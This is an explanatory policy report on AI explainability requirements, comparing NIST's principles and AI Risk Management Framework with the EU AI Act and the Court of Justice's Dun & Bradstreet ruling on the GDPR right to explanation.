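The most obvious change was to the scope. The draft called for AI systems to give evidence or reasons for *all* their outputs, as Nextgov reported. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2020), which represents large technology companies, objected that many uses of AI need no explanation, such as an app that turns a profile picture into a Renaissance portrait. It also asked NIST to remove the word "obligates". The Center for Data Innovation added in its *Comments to NIST on Explainable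 AI* (2020) that accuracy and reliability probably matter more to users' trust than explainability does. In the final version, the Explanation principle is only a condition for calling a system explainable.

The final version also covers explanations of a system's processes, which makes it more useful to auditors. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, had pointed out that people may need to know where the training data came from to understand an output.

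However, the new wording allows an explanation to omit the reason for an output. In the draft, an explanation had to reflect the system's process for generating the output. In the final version, it can reflect the reason for the output "and/or" the system's process. The bird app's makers could publish an accurate account of its design and training data without saying why it mistook an aeroplane for a stork, and still claim to have met the principle. The EU guidelines ask for an explanation of the "decision-making process", so a parole board could similarly describe the process without giving the reason for a particular decision.

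Rudin (2020) made the sharpest criticism of the draft. It attributed to her the claim that deep neural networks are inherently black boxes, which she said was "absolutely NOT" her position. She had recommended interpretable neural networks for work with images. Her main objection was that the draft assumed developers would start with a black box and treated interpretable models as an afterthought. The final version corrects the misattribution, partly in wording she supplied, and cites newer methods for building decision trees that she had suggested. It also describes interpretable models before post hoc explanations, but the principles still contain no preference for them. This is a missed opportunity, because an interpretable model is its own explanation and so avoids most of the difficulty of checking whether an explanation is accurate.

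NIST did not take up some other requests. CDT wanted the Knowledge Limits principle to cover whether a system suits its purpose. A recruitment tool, for example, could process every CV as its designers intended while measuring traits unrelated to the job. ITI asked NIST to make clear that nobody should use the principles to test or certify products yet, because the principles were not quantifiable and a certificate could create false confidence. That warning would have been worth including, since the final version offers little on measurement.

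### Explanation and interpretation

Even an accurate, well-written explanation may leave out what people need to know. In Broniatowski's example of a car's "check engine" light, the explanation is that the car's computer detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

In his terms, an explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, usually in detail. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's own goals and values. He argues that developers mainly need explanations, so they can find and fix faults, while most users, regulators and policymakers mainly need interpretations.

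His medical example is a system that advises a doctor not to prescribe antibiotics because it estimates a 5–10% chance that the patient's infection is bacterial. To explain the advice, the system would list the patient's symptoms, the weight it gives each one, and the calculation behind the estimate. To interpret it, the system would state that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by encouraging resistant bacteria. The doctor can weigh these points against what she knows about the patient, and may still prescribe antibiotics to someone who is especially vulnerable to infection.

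The distinction comes from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of memory and decision-making. According to the theory, people store information in two forms at once, a "verbatim" form that keeps the exact details and a "gist" that keeps the essential meaning. They prefer to decide using the simplest gist that still separates their options, often just the difference between "some risk" and "no risk".

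The gist a person takes from a result depends on their background knowledge. Suppose a classifier chooses between two equally common answers and is right only 26.7% of the time. A beginner will think it useless, but an expert will see that reversing its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time. The expert will also see that a classifier with 52.4% accuracy is hardly better than tossing a coin.

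Broniatowski cites several kinds of evidence for the theory. In their own fields, experts rely on gist more than novices do. Expert tennis players, for example, tend to justify their shots by the goals of the game, while novices focus on the mechanics of the stroke. In one experiment, people with too much information made better decisions when they thought about the problem more abstractly.

Most of this research concerns medicine, risk, reading and memory, and Broniatowski took part in some of it. In 2021 there was little direct evidence on AI. He cites preliminary results in which a leading explanation method did not improve people's accuracy but a more accurate AI system did. These results suggest that technical explanations may not help users much, but they do not show that interpretations would help more.

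An interpretation can also mislead people if it doesn't give the algorithm's real reasons. In another of Broniatowski's examples, an algorithm recommends rejecting a woman's application to rent a home. The interpretation is that she has no rental history, so she knows what to work on. But if the algorithm really marked her down for her age, she could spend years building up a rental history without improving her chances. An interpretation therefore has to be true as well as simple, and only someone who has examined the mechanism can check that it is true. US credit rules, which he quotes, require lenders to describe the factors "actually considered or scored".

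The two NIST reports are somewhat at odds. Phillips and colleagues treat meaningfulness and accuracy as properties of a single explanation, and warn that more of one can mean less of the other. If Broniatowski is right, a system could avoid much of that conflict by giving a technical explanation and a plain interpretation separately. The antibiotics system could give its developer the calculation and the doctor the three points about benefit and harm. A tester could then check the calculation against the model, and ask doctors whether the three points helped them decide.

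The two reports also use "interpretable" differently. In the report on the four principles, a "self-interpretable" model is one people can read directly, such as a decision tree. In the psychology report, a decision tree may not be interpretable, because a user can follow every branch and still not know what the result means for her. NIST chose the psychology report's meaning for its 2023 framework.

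Broniatowski argues that no single measure of explainability or interpretability could work for everyone, because people differ in mathematical ability and in how much effort they like to put into a decision. He says researchers should develop measures for particular audiences, but he does not propose a test of either quality himself. Work on such measures was still under way four years later, when Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, presented a study intended to supply psychological measures of both.

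## Explainability in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's two 2021 reports are about what makes an explanation good. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organisations deciding whether to build, buy or keep using a particular AI system, and explanations are one of many things for them to consider. Congress required NIST to write the framework, but using it is voluntary. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government.

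The first part of the framework describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One is that the system is valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job correctly and consistently. The others are safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The second part lists 72 outcomes for organisations to work towards, under four functions called GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. Suppose a state office that pays unemployment benefits buys software that scores each claim for the risk of fraud. It could apply the functions as follows:

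- Under GOVERN, the office's managers set policies and decide who is responsible for the software.
- Under MAP, they work out what the software is for, who will use it, whom it could harm and when it stops being dependable.
- Under MEASURE, they test it.
- Under MANAGE, they decide what to do about any problems, which can include switching the software off.

Only one of the 72 outcomes, MEASURE 2.9, is about explaining the system.

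### Where explainability ranks

In NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics, "valid and reliable" forms the base, because a system cannot be trustworthy without it. "Accountable and transparent" appears as a vertical box, because it relates to all the others. "Explainable and interpretable" is one of the other five, which have no special position.

The diagram implies that an explanation cannot make up for a system that does not work. If most of the claims the fraud software flags are honest, clearly explaining every score will not make the software trustworthy. The diagram also separates explainability from transparency, whereas the EU expert group made explainability part of transparency. Under NIST's scheme, the office could do well on transparency by publishing the software's error rates and still do badly on explainability.

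The framework is less clear about whether a system can be trustworthy without being explainable. NIST calls accurate systems "undesirable" if they are opaque and uninterpretable, and says trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. But it also says that all seven characteristics rarely apply in every setting and that some matter more than others in a given situation. An organisation can therefore decide that explainability matters little for its system and still follow the framework.

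The EU group tied the need for explicability to how serious the consequences of an error would be. NIST gives similar advice on transparency and accountability for cases where life and liberty are at stake, but its passage on explainability includes no such advice. More generally, NIST recommends the most thorough risk management for the highest risks.

### What happened, how and why

In the NIST framework, transparency can answer what happened in a system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. NIST defines explainability more fully as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its "designed functional purposes".

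Suppose the fraud software gives a woman's claim 87 points out of 100, and the office holds her payment because its cut-off is 80. The three answers might be:

| Characteristic | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What happened? | The software scored the claim at 87, and the office's rule put the payment on hold. |
| Explainability | How? | The software adds points for certain features of a claim. Sharing a bank account with another claimant added the most. |
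| Interpretability | Why, and what does it mean? | A shared account can mean that one person is collecting several people's benefits. The clerk should check that the other claimant exists. |

It is hard to separate how a system reached a result from why it did. "The shared bank account raised the score" describes how the software reached its result, but it also gives a reason why. NIST suggests that organisations can often address risks to interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction. The office could therefore use this sentence to claim that its software is both explainable and interpretable, even though the clerk would still not know what to do about the score.

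Transparency and explainability also overlap. NIST includes the model's structure under transparency, and that structure is part of the mechanism that an explanation is supposed to represent.

The meaning of an output also depends on whose purposes count. NIST's definition of interpretability refers to the purposes the system was designed for, but its answer to the "why" question refers to the meaning for the user. The designers built the software to direct clerks to claims worth checking, so to them a score of 87 means that a clerk should check the claim. To the woman, it means that she has no money for the rent until she can prove that her brother, who shares her account, is a real person.

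In an appendix, NIST distinguishes end users from "affected individuals", who do not necessarily interact with the system. The passage on explainability mentions people who operate, oversee or use a system, but not people who are only affected by it. The two questions on explainability in the EU group's assessment list have the same gap.

### Reassurance or safeguard

In its passage on explainability, NIST explicitly assumes that "perceptions of negative risk" come from people's inability to make sense of a system's output or put it in context. The passage itself gives no evidence for this but refers readers to the two 2021 reports.

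Taken literally, the assumption implies that an explanation reassures people by removing the confusion that made them worry. But the woman's worry may be justified. Suppose she shares her account with no one, and a clerk mistyped her account number so that it matched a stranger's. A good explanation would show her that the software had marked her down because of the clerk's error. She would then fully understand the output and have more reason to worry about the software than before.

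Elsewhere in the framework, NIST describes the opposite problem, that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings and often see them as more objective than humans. A clerk who thinks this way perceives too little risk, so a useful explanation would sometimes make him more suspicious of the system.

Other passages treat explanation as a safeguard. NIST points out that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit, and it lists inscrutability as one reason risks are hard to measure. The stated purpose of MEASURE 2.9 is "responsible use and governance", not confidence.

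These two views of explanation lead to different tests. An office that wanted to reassure people would ask claimants whether the letter had made them less worried, while one that wanted a safeguard would check whether clerks and claimants caught more mistakes with the explanation than without it. NIST could have left out the assumption, since none of its practical advice depends on it, and an organisation that takes it seriously may measure reassurance when it should measure whether people catch more mistakes.

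### The wording of MEASURE 2.9

Under MEASURE 2.9, the AI model is "explained, validated, and documented". The organisation also relates the system's output to the setting it described under MAP, so that people can use and govern the system responsibly.

The wording does not specify who should explain the model or to whom. It also applies "validated" to the model, not to the explanation. The international standard that NIST quotes defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that something meets the requirements for its intended use. The benefits office could validate its software's ability to find fraud, attach an untested list of reasons to each score, and still meet the outcome.

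MEASURE 2.9 is less strict than neighbouring outcomes. Under MEASURE 2.5, the organisation demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable. Under MEASURE 2.6, it demonstrates that the system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept. MEASURE 2.9 does not call for the organisation to demonstrate that the explanations are good, and it sets no minimum standard for them.

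Some of the more general outcomes could partly make up for this:

- MAP 2.2 has the organisation document the system's knowledge limits, the subject of one of NIST's four principles.
- MEASURE 1.1 has it record any characteristics that it will not or cannot measure. An office that had never tested its explanations would have to admit this in its own files.
- MEASURE 3.3 covers ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal against outcomes. If many appeals succeeded because the stated reason was wrong, the office would learn that its explanations were unreliable.

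An office that worked through all of these carefully would learn a lot about its explanations, but it would have to make the connection itself.

### What the Playbook adds

The Playbook is an online companion to the framework, with suggested actions for each outcome. For MEASURE 2.9, NIST suggests that organisations:

- use inherently explainable models, such as decision trees and rule-based models, "when possible or available";
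- test explanations before deployment, to get feedback from end users and people the system might affect on whether the explanations are accurate, clear and understandable;
- explain the system in several ways, for instance with visualisations and measures of how much each feature matters;
- test explanations for properties such as fidelity, consistency and robustness, and assess their resistance to manipulation;
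- document the type of model, its training data, its proposed uses and the thresholds at which it makes decisions;
- report error rates for different demographic groups;
- test whether the model changes over time.

In the Playbook, under MEASURE 2.8 on transparency and accountability, NIST also suggests testing explanations with different audiences. One of these is "decision subjects", the people an organisation makes decisions about, and one aim is to give them some recourse. The framework's passage on explainability leaves out these people, such as a woman whose payment is on hold.

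The Playbook's best advice is to test explanations before deployment, but users cannot provide all the feedback this requires. Claimants can tell the office whether a letter is clear, but they cannot know whether the shared bank account really raised the score. Only a tester with access to the software could find out, by changing the account number in a copy of the claim and running it again.

The suggestion to test fidelity covers this kind of check. Consistency usually means that similar cases get similar explanations, and robustness means that a trivial change to a case does not change its explanation. If the office wrote "Street" instead of "St" in the woman's address, for example, the software's explanation should not switch to her employment history. The Playbook names these properties but does not describe how to test for them, though its reading list includes research on the subject.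 The list also includes a paper by Buçinca and colleagues on how people's ratings of explanations can mislead the researchers evaluating them.

The preference for inherently explainable models goes further than NIST's four principles and comes closest to the question about the simplest suitable model that the EU group dropped from its list. "When possible" is a weak condition because a developer can almost always build a decision tree. The more important question is how much accuracy, if any, the organisation would lose by using one. The fraud software uses tabular data, on which simple models often do as well as complicated ones, so the office could reasonably ask its supplier for a comparison.

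All the suggestions for testing explanations are in the Playbook:

| Check | In the framework's outcomes | In the Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the model | Yes | Yes |
| Using an inherently explainable model | No | Yes, when possible or available |
| Testing explanations with users before deployment | No | Yes |
| Testing explanations with the people a decision is about | No | Yes, under MEASURE 2.8 |
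| Testing whether explanations are faithful | No | Yes |
| Testing whether someone could manipulate them | No | Yes |
| A minimum result | No | No |

An organisation can adopt the framework without using the Playbook, or follow only the Playbook suggestions that suit it. The Playbook leaves each organisation to decide what level of explainability or interpretability its system's purpose requires. A deployer that buys its software may also depend on the supplier for the answer. The framework warns that a developer may not be open about the measures it used, or may have used different ones from the deployer's.

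### Why NIST sets no thresholds

NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment for several reasons. It wrote the framework for organisations of every size in every sector, and it wanted a catalogue of outcomes instead of "one-size-fits-all requirements". How much risk is acceptable depends on the use, the law and industry norms, and it changes over time. People also interpret explanations differently, according to their preferences, traits and skills.

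Experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure trustworthiness. NIST warns that a measure can be too simple, miss differences between groups of people, or be gamed. For example, if the government required every explanation to be readable by a twelve-year-old, organisations could comply with short, simple letters that gave the wrong reason.

Organisations also sometimes face trade-offs between interpretability and either accuracy or privacy. Telling the woman which claim shares her bank account would help her contest the score, but it would also reveal that the other person is claiming benefits. Measurement can show that such a conflict exists but, according to NIST, cannot settle it, because the answer depends on the values at stake.

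These are good reasons not to set a single pass mark, but they do not explain why MEASURE 2.9 does not provide for each organisation to set its own. NIST did this for safety in MEASURE 2.6, which refers to the organisation's risk tolerance without dictating what it should be. Under a similar provision for explanations, the benefits office might decide in advance what share of claimants should be able to name the fact that held up their payment, and then test whether that many can.

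Without such a commitment, an organisation can report success by whatever measure it chooses. The office could wait for the results of a staff survey, see that 93% of clerks consider the scores clear, and announce that it has achieved MEASURE 2.9, even if the clerks hold as many honest claims as before. It could also skip MEASURE 2.9 and still say it uses the framework, since NIST allows organisations to select from the categories and subcategories.

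NIST does provide some checks. Under MEASURE 1.3, independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system take part in regular assessments. Users and affected communities are also supposed to be consulted, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation being assessed decides whether to do so. An outsider could judge the office's claim only if the office published how it had tested its explanations and what it found, and no outcome in the framework specifically calls for that.

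### Who uses the framework

Software companies have built the framework into their products. SAS, a US data analysis software company, provides a workflow for developing AI models in which developers write a testing strategy that follows the Playbook's guidelines for MEASURE 1.1. The workflow includes questions to guide the strategy, but developers do not have to record their answers. This makes the framework convenient to adopt, but an auditor might later find no record of why the developers had not tested the explanations.

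The US Department of State adapted the framework in a guide to AI and human rights for governments, companies and civil society. NIST calls such adaptations "profiles". It listed the guide on its website in January 2025, along with Japanese and Arabic translations of the framework.

Some US states have given NIST's work legal weight. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation themselves and otherwise complied with the framework or a comparable one. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 contains a similar defence, which refers to NIST's Generative AI Profile of 2024. These defences make the vagueness of the framework's outcomes a bigger problem, because a court applying one like Colorado's might have to decide what complying with MEASURE 2.9 means, with very little guidance from the text.

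Federal regulators do not necessarily start from NIST's framework. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has written its own framework for examiners who review how banks use AI in areas such as credit and fraud detection. Its executive summary builds on banks' existing risk management and does not mention NIST's framework. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. None of the OCC framework's sixteen components, which include testing, documentation and transparency, has explainability in its title.

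These examples show that NIST's framework has influenced companies and lawmakers, but not that anyone has received a better explanation because of it. NIST wrote in 2023 that it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems. An evaluation of explanations could compare how many wrong decisions users caught in organisations that followed the Playbook's advice on testing and in similar organisations that did not.

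### The revision

In its Roadmap for the framework, NIST lists guidance on explainability and interpretability among its top priorities, along with guidance on trade-offs. It says the explainability guidance is needed to connect research on explanation more directly to risk management. The Roadmap gives no date for this guidance, and NIST's part in the work depends partly on its resources.

NIST is revising the framework, following the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, but does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, and its main page for the framework still offers version 1.0. The White House's instructions do not require NIST to change MEASURE 2.9, but the instruction on diversity could affect the Playbook's suggestion to report error rates for different demographic groups, depending on how broadly NIST interprets that instruction.

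The framework's name may also change. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST updated its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order, but the page still lists the framework as the "AI Risk Management Framework".

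### Explainability in critical infrastructure

NIST has begun work on a profile for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water services. The concept note *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), published in April, lists four "stringent requirements" for the sector: explainability, deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output), graceful degradation and fail-safe operation.

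This position is firmer than the framework's, which treats explainability as one characteristic to balance against six others. It makes sense for a power grid, where an engineer advised to shut down a substation may have only minutes to decide whether the software has found a real fault or is reacting to a broken sensor.

One example in the note is a diagnostic assistant that gives "traceable, auditable rationales" for its recommendations with the help of an AI bill of materials, an inventory of a system's components. An inventory can show which model and data produced a recommendation, but not that the stated rationale is the real one, so the profile will also need a test of faithfulness. Sheh and Stanley promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps", but the note does not yet contain a measure of explainability.

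### The drafts on documentation and testing

NIST is also writing "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it plans to give to private standards organisations. Those organisations will probably change the texts before adopting them. NIST chose documentation and testing as the first two subjects, and both affect whether an outsider could check an explanation.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) gives guidance on what developers should tell the public about their models and datasets, and lists items to include. The first full draft appeared in July 2026, and NIST accepted comments on it until 16 September. NIST had originally considered covering whole AI systems too, but its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed limiting the scope to datasets and models.

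The narrower scope leaves out much of what a person affected by a decision needs to know. Documentation of the fraud model could cover its training data and error rate, but not the office's cut-off of 80, the screen on which the clerk reads the score or the letter to the claimant, which belong to the wider system. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that CDT, a digital rights group, objected to the exclusion. CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact, and that researchers have already developed several frameworks for documenting whole systems. It wanted NIST to at least commit to covering systems in future work.

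The zero draft on testing is less advanced. *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, dates the outline to 29 July 2025, and a year later NIST's website still had only an outline. The planned standard will give organisations a general approach to testing, based on requirements and objectives they define themselves. It "will not focus on specific TEVV methods" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation).

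NIST's *Outline* puts specific methods in an appendix because they are diverse and some are not mature. This is true of methods for checking explanations, and standardizing an unreliable one could do harm. But the appendix could describe the better-established checks and what each can miss. The benefits office could then name one in its contract with the software supplier.

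## What European law requires by way of explanation

The EU turned some of its expert group's advice into binding law in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that other regulators had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

The Act refers to the guidelines in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for a European law. Recital 27 lists the group's seven requirements, calls them non-binding, and describes transparency as including traceability and explainability. Nobody can breach a recital, although courts use recitals to interpret the articles that follow. The principle of explicability has no article of its own, but parts of it reached the articles:

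- Traceability became Article 12, under which high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically in logs.
- Openness about what a system can and cannot do became part of Article 13.
- Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system became part of Article 50.
- The demand for a "suitable explanation" of decisions that significantly affect people's lives became Article 86, in a narrower form.

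The law does not include the question about the simplest and most interpretable model, which the group had already dropped from its assessment list. No article requires developers to prefer an interpretable model or prohibits deployers from using one that nobody can interpret.

Most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The expert group had said that the need for explicability depends on how serious an error would be, and left each organisation to judge that. The Act largely replaces this judgment with a list, though a provider can still argue that a system on the list performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk.

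### Article 13: what providers owe deployers

Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act does not define "interpret". The word seems closest here to NIST's sense, knowing what an output means in context, since a deployer can use a score appropriately without following the calculation behind it.

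Suppose a hospital buys software that scores applicants for nursing jobs out of 100. The provider must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These instructions must include the software's purpose, its accuracy in testing, any known circumstances that could put people's rights at risk, and the measures for human oversight. If the software is less accurate for nurses who trained abroad, the hospital should learn this from the instructions.

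Two items on the list concern explanation directly. One is the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and the other is information that helps deployers interpret that output. Both are required only "where applicable", and the Act does not specify when they apply. A provider whose model gives no reasons could argue that the first item does not apply. But the general duty to make the system sufficiently transparent has no such qualifier, so a system that gives only a score, with no guidance on its meaning, should still fail to meet that duty.

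Leaving out the accuracy figure or writing instructions that only a specialist could follow would be a clear breach. An unfaithful explanation is a harder case. Suppose the software shows "limited experience in intensive care" beside a low score, but that experience didn't affect the score. The word "correct" applies to the instructions, not to each explanation the software generates. However, if the instructions describe these reasons as the model's actual grounds, the instructions are incorrect. An inspector could test whether the experience affected the score by adding two years of intensive care work to a copy of the application and running it again.

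Under Article 99, a provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For AI in regulated products, the Commission can limit Articles 13 and 14 where the product's safety law gives at least equivalent protection. Article 13 doesn't entitle the applicant to any information, because the provider owes it only to the hospital.

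### Article 14: interpreting the output correctly

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to deliver it in a form that the people assigned by the deployer can oversee. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must be able, among other things, to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias (relying on the output out of habit), interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it.

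The word "correctly" implies that an overseer can misinterpret the output and that someone could measure how often. The provider could show the hospital's recruiters 50 scored applications, including ten in which the software had misread a certificate, and count how many of the ten they catch. Article 14 does not require such a test. It requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and takes into account the interpretation tools "available". It makes more sense to read "available" as covering the tools that exist in the field than only those supplied with the system, because otherwise a provider could lower the standard by supplying none.

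The provision on automation bias is similar to DARPA's aim of appropriate trust but weaker, because a recruiter can be aware of the bias and still accept every score. A provider might also claim that a warning on the screen is enough. Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers, so a provider that relies on explanations to meet Article 14 should check that they help overseers reject bad output.

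Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm any match made by a remote biometric system, such as face recognition in a public square, before the deployer acts on it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law treats it as disproportionate. An inspector can check compliance by looking for two names in the file, but has no comparable way to check whether a recruiter interpreted a score correctly.

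A provider would breach Article 14 if its software gave overseers no way to override a score. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a hospital that forbade its recruiters to depart from the ranking would also be in breach.

### Article 86: an explanation for the person affected

The Commission's original proposal for the Act contained no rights for people affected by AI systems, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) recounts. The version that Parliament approved in March 2024 contained several such rights, including a right to an explanation.

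Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can claim an explanation when four conditions are met:

- A deployer has taken a decision about them on the basis of a system's output.
- The system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

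The deployer must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Recital 171 adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The recital also refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, a stricter condition than the article's.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has three exceptions. It does not cover AI systems used in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. Other European laws, or national laws that comply with European law, can restrict it. It also applies only to the extent that no other European law already provides the same right. There is no exception for systems that are too complicated to explain, although the expert group had allowed substitutes for explanation in such cases.

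A hospital that ignored a rejected applicant's request for an explanation would clearly be in breach. So would one that told her a panel had considered her application when the software had rejected it before anyone read it, because that misstates the system's role.

Most disputes will probably be about less obviously inadequate answers. The hospital might write, "Our software scored your application at 41. We interviewed everyone who scored above 70." This accurately describes the system's role, and the score is arguably the main element of the decision. But the applicant still doesn't know why she scored 41, and if the software misread her nursing certificate, she can't find out. In light of recital 171, this answer should not be enough, since it gives her nothing to contest, but the article itself does not settle the point.

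### The older right in the GDPR

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, contains an older right that overlaps with Article 86. Its Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask the organisation responsible for processing their personal data (the controller) for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

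Lawyers long disagreed over whether Article 15(1)(h) required an explanation of an individual decision or only a general description of the system. The EU's highest court answered the question on 27 February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

In the Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was protected as a trade secret.

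The information the company had given her was of little use. It consisted of a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had been given "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, although the real assessment had led to her rejection. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR. The company provided nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, so CK went back to court.

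The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert listed four things: the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check that the information was accurate. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure European law required.

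### What is enough and what is not

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and how it led to the result. They can require the controller to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using their personal data to reach that result.

The judges began with the word "meaningful", which has different shades of meaning in the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese words suggest usefulness, the Romanian one relevance, and the Spanish and Polish ones importance. The English and German words can mean that the information is intelligible or that it is valuable. The judges treated all these meanings as complementary, so the information must be useful and intelligible as well as true.

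They also considered what the right is for. People need to understand the reasons for an automated decision in order to give their view of it and contest it. From this the Court drew some practical conclusions:

- Handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, because it is not concise or intelligible.
- A detailed description of every step in the process is not enough either, for the same reason.
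- The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the controller used, and how.
- A complicated system does not excuse the controller from explaining it.
- For profiling like CK's, the national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A counterfactual explanation describes how different data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that the company would have passed her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. The Court offered this as one acceptable form of explanation, so controllers may use others.

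The judges also addressed the contradiction between the good score and the refusal. If the company's real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, it had to explain how it had arrived at the real one.

### Trade secrets

Controllers often claim that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data. Under the ruling, a controller that believes this must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

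The company therefore does not make the final decision about what stays secret. The Court also ruled out a provision of Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a business secret, because a country cannot fix the outcome of this balancing in advance. The outcome also cannot be a refusal to provide any information. In CK's case, a judge might see the whole formula and allow her to see only the factors that counted against her.

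### Whether the ruling gives a better test

The ruling gives a more usable test than the EU guidelines did. The guidelines allowed other measures in place of an explanation when a system was a black box, but under the ruling complexity does not remove the duty to explain. The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement. Neither the guidelines' passages on explanation nor the assessment list required it. A court or an authority applies the test, whereas organisations graded their own answers to the assessment list.

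An authority could check a counterfactual explanation fairly easily by changing the length of residence in a copy of CK's record and scoring the copy again.

The Vienna court had also asked whether people must receive enough information to verify an explanation. It feared that the right would otherwise be worthless, since a controller could provide false information. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list, and its answer entitles people to a true explanation but does not give them the means to prove that it is true. CK could tell that something was wrong only because her good score contradicted the refusal. If the company had given her a plausible but false reason, she would probably have believed it. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for an investigation, but someone must first give them a reason to start one.

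A true counterfactual can also mislead. A scoring model may use dozens of facts, and many changes might have produced a pass. The company could cite CK's short residence but omit her age, which might have mattered more and which she could have challenged as discrimination. The Court did not specify how many variations a controller has to report or who chooses them. A sensible rule would be to report the facts that mattered most, including those the person cannot change.

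The least developed part of the test is whether recipients understand the explanation. It has to be intelligible, but the controller does not have to try it out on anyone, and the ruling does not specify what share of recipients must understand it. A judge will decide whether the letter is intelligible by reading it, and judges have much more experience of reading difficult letters than most phone customers do.

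### Two readings of Article 86

The ruling gives the GDPR right more substance and raises the question of what Article 86 adds. The two differ in several ways:

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller, which can be the company that calculated a score | The deployer that took the decision |
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, in any field | Those based on the output of an Annex III system, even if a person took them |
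| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Time limit | One month, with a possible extension | None stated |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In most cases, whatever each country sets |

On one reading, Article 86 creates a real right. Its main advantage over the GDPR right is that it covers decisions in which a person has the final say. Many organisations have an employee make the decision using the software's output, which can take it outside the GDPR right. If a hospital recruiter looks at the scores, reads a few applications and draws up the shortlist herself, her decision is based on the software's output but is not solely automated.

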